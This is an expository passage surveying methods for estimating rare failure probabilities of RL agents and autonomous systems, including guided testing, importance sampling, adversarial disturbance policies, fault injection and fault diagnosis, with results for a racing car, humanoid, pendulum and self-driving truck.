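Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, reduced the number of trials needed by choosing which starting situations to test. They trained a network to predict the probability that an agent fails from a given starting situation. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. They also gave the network the agent's stage of training and amount of random exploration, so that it could account for differences between versions of the agent.

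To find a failure, the program draws 1,000 or 10,000 possible starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. One test used a simulated racing car, where the start was the shape of the track and a failure was a collision with a wall. The other used a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from a given pose.

| Median episodes until the first failure | Racing car | Humanoid |
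|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Testing guided by the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving over five agents | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |

The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more episodes than that training to have a 95% chance of finding one failure. With the predictor's training time included, the saving in hours was smaller, at 27-fold for the car and 61-fold for the humanoid.

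Estimating the failure probability is harder than finding one failure, because the tests must cover every kind of failure in the right proportions. The program chooses only the start of each episode, and the same start can lead to failure in one episode and not in another. The estimate varies least if the program draws each start in proportion to P(x)√f(x), where P(x) is the start's true probability and f(x) is the probability of failure from it, and then corrects for this by importance sampling. If two starts are equally common but one is 100 times as risky, the program draws the riskier one ten times as often. Estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

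The estimates also helped to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so there was no basis for choosing among them. The version chosen using guided tests was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random tests. Reliability rose and fell during training, and the version chosen using guided tests was not the last one.

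The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar situations. If one starting condition is ten times as risky as another for both agents, the predictor can learn this from the weak agent, even if it badly misjudges how often the strong agent fails. But an early walking policy may fall when any motor fails, while the final policy falls only when a rear knee motor fails on a slope. The early falls would then be a poor guide to where to test the final policy. If the motors always worked during training, the predictor would have no examples of motor failures.

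Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the estimate from the random tests if those produce several failures. This at most doubles the work, but it doesn't help when the random tests produce no failures.

### Steering a simulation towards failure

A controller may fail because of a bad start or an unlucky series of small disturbances. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a second policy that chooses the disturbance at each step. The test controller balances a pendulum against random pushes for 20 steps and fails in about two runs out of 100,000.

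The best steering policy has a simple form. Let V(s) be the probability of failure from state s, and Q(s, a) the probability after disturbance a. If a naturally occurs with probability π(a | s), the steering policy should choose it with probability

q(a | s) = π(a | s) Q(s, a) / V(s).

A push that doubles the risk of a fall thus becomes twice as likely. One of the two algorithms learns Q and derives the steering policy from it, and the other is a policy-gradient method. Failures are too rare to learn from at first, so both algorithms first count the worst runs in each batch as failures, then tighten the definition until only real failures count. Each run's weight is the product of π/q over all its steps.

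The team gave every method 50,000 runs and repeated each experiment ten times. With continuously varying pushes, random sampling had an average error of 103%, since 50,000 runs contain about one failure. With two steering policies, the policy-gradient method had an error of 10% and the value-based method had an error of 30%. The cross-entropy method, an older technique, had an error of 25%. In this experiment, its pushes did not depend on the pendulum's state.

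With only one steering policy, the policy-gradient estimates were 51% too low on average. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but a single policy tended to find failures in only one direction, so the estimates left out about half of the failure probability. The ten estimates differed by only a few percentage points, so repeating the test would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

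The opposite error is also possible. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* that if the sampling concentrates on one group of failures, a run that happens to land in another group can have an enormous weight and ruin the estimate.

### Longer tasks and a commercial truck

Corso and colleagues reported that both algorithms failed when each disturbance consisted of many numbers. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025), from the same university, describes a successor that handles longer and more complex tasks. The method keeps a set of simulated runs and proposes a replacement for each one. A replacement with a higher weight than the current run always enters the set,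 and one with a lower weight enters with a probability equal to its weight divided by the current run's. The set gradually fills with likely failures, and the steering policy learns to imitate them. Near-failures count partly, which guides the search before it finds a real failure.

| System | Steps | Failures per 100,000 runs | Error, random sampling | Error, Corso's policy-gradient method | Error, new method |
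|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 5.9 | 28% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 6.6 | 74% | 94% | 9% |

The older method did worse than random sampling on three of the four systems. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to it, because its error on the pendulum is close to what Corso and colleagues found with one steering policy, and they reached 10% with two.

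None of these systems fails as rarely as once in ten million runs. Delecki and colleagues calculated the errors by comparison with the true failure probabilities, which they estimated from ten million random runs. A system that fails once in ten million runs would fail about once in that sample, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The accuracy of such methods at very low probabilities therefore has to be extrapolated from cases where random testing still works.

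Work from 2026 applies these ideas to new systems. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses adaptive sampling on very reliable language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses it to certify safe starting states. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and errors in its perceived position may cause a collision. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 simulated episodes, but by the 3/n rule the collision probability could still be as high as one in 670.

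A reinforcement learning agent that chose the errors caused a collision in about 95% of 300 episodes, mostly by choosing very unlikely errors. A second method, which learns to generate dangerous but plausible errors, caused nine collisions in 300 episodes. In four of these, the truck could not have braked hard enough. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Both methods found failures, but the team did not estimate the overall probability of failure.

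They also assumed the truck's sensor errors rather than measuring them. They used random errors at the limit of what a specification might allow, and argue that a better sensor should be at least as safe. This is reasonable for ordinary noise but not for every fault. Independent random errors almost never all point the same way, so random testing would hardly ever include a sensor that always places the other vehicle too far ahead.

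### The chance of a fault and the chance of a fall

For a hardware fault, the probability of failure is a product:

P(fault and failure) = P(fault) × P(failure | fault).

Fault injection causes the fault in every run, so it measures only the second factor, the probability that the fault leads to a failure. The table combines figures from different robots to show the scale. The 19% is the share of simulated runs with a dead motor in which the robot dog with an arm fell, and the 82% is the share of silent corruptions in Walker2D that stopped the run early. The corruption rate comes from Half-Cheetah, and the motor's failure rate is invented.

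| Fault | Chance per hour | Share that end in a fall | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead motor | 1 in 1,000 | 19% | 1 in 5,300 hours |
| Silent corruption from radiation | 114 in a billion | 82% | 1 in 10.7 million hours |

A test with 1,000 injected motor faults would produce about 190 falls and estimate the 19% chance of a fall after a fault to within about 2.5 percentage points. Without injection, observing that many falls would take a million hours of operation. But if the motor failed once in 10,000 hours instead of once in 1,000, the robot would fall a tenth as often and the injection test would give the same result. The motor's failure rate therefore has to come from other evidence, such as repair records, endurance tests or, for faults caused by radiation, neutron-beam tests.

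Ranking faults only by the second factor, how often they end in a fall, can set the wrong priorities. Corruption ends in a fall four times as often as a dead motor does, but dead motors are so much more common that halving the share of them that end in a fall would prevent about 1,000 times as many falls as eliminating corruption.

The injected faults must also occur in realistic circumstances. Suppose a robot falls after 10% of motor failures on flat ground and 60% of those on stairs, and spends 5% of its time on stairs. Faults injected at random times would end in a fall 12.5% of the time. But climbing strains the motors, and if half of all real failures happen on stairs, 35% of real failures end in a fall. Multiplying 12.5% by the correct failure rate would underestimate the rate of falls by a factor of almost three.

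### Finding the faulty part

After a failure, engineers need to know which part to repair. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) define this as a research problem in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, a proposal presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. A diagnosis program receives the policy, a simulator of the working system and a record of observed states. A function scores how well the record fits normal operation, from 0 to 1. If the score is at or below a threshold, the program must find a set of faulty components that would explain the record.

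A "component" here is an action, such as "turn left", or an action in one particular state. A weak fault model describes only how each component should behave, so the program can label it normal or abnormal. This may be enough to replace a part quickly. A strong fault model also describes how each fault behaves, which helps to explain the failure and update the policy.

If the environment and the policy are both deterministic and the record is complete, the program can simulate each step and find the first that went wrong. Randomness makes this harder. In FrozenLake, a standard task on slippery ice, an agent that tries to move left may slide up or down instead. A single upward move is therefore not evidence of a fault, but a move to the right is, because normal slipping never causes it. Intermittent faults are harder still, because the program must consider, at every step, both that the fault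 occurred and that it did not.

Natan and colleagues provide recorded runs from seven standard tasks, including balancing a pole and the video game Pong, but no diagnosis algorithm or results. Each fault replaces the chosen action with another according to a fixed rule, with three rules for the pole and ten for every other task. The experimenter sets the probability of a fault at each step, and a probability of 1 makes the fault permanent. These faults resemble crossed wires or dropped commands. The benchmark does not include frozen sensors or flipped network weights.

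### Faults that nobody listed

A strong fault model covers only the faults in its list, and Natan and colleagues leave learning new ones to future work. The tests of failure probability are similarly limited to the disturbances in their simulators. The truck's simulator included errors in one vehicle's position, and the pendulum's included pushes. Better sampling finds rare combinations of these disturbances, but it cannot find faults that the simulator leaves out, such as a cracked gear.

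A statistical certificate applies only to the conditions tested, which can be easy to overlook. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for policies whose internal workings the buyer cannot inspect. The test runs 10,000 simulated episodes in each setting and accepts the policy there if its failure probability is at most 5%, with 90% confidence across the settings. One policy for steering a simulated robot past hazards to a goal failed in 2.9% of undisturbed episodes and correctly passed in that setting. It failed in 68% of episodes when strong random noise was added to its observations and actions. The full set of tests also covers delays, altered friction and mass, and different layouts, but not dead motors.

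Real operation is the only test that doesn't require a list of possible failures, because it includes whatever actually goes wrong, but it is slow. A fleet of 96 robots running day and night collects about 840,000 hours of operation a year. A year without any unlisted kind of failure would show, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen less than once per 280,000 hours of robot operation. Showing that they happen less than once per ten million hours would take about 36 years without one, and changing the policy or the hardware during that time would weaken the evidence.
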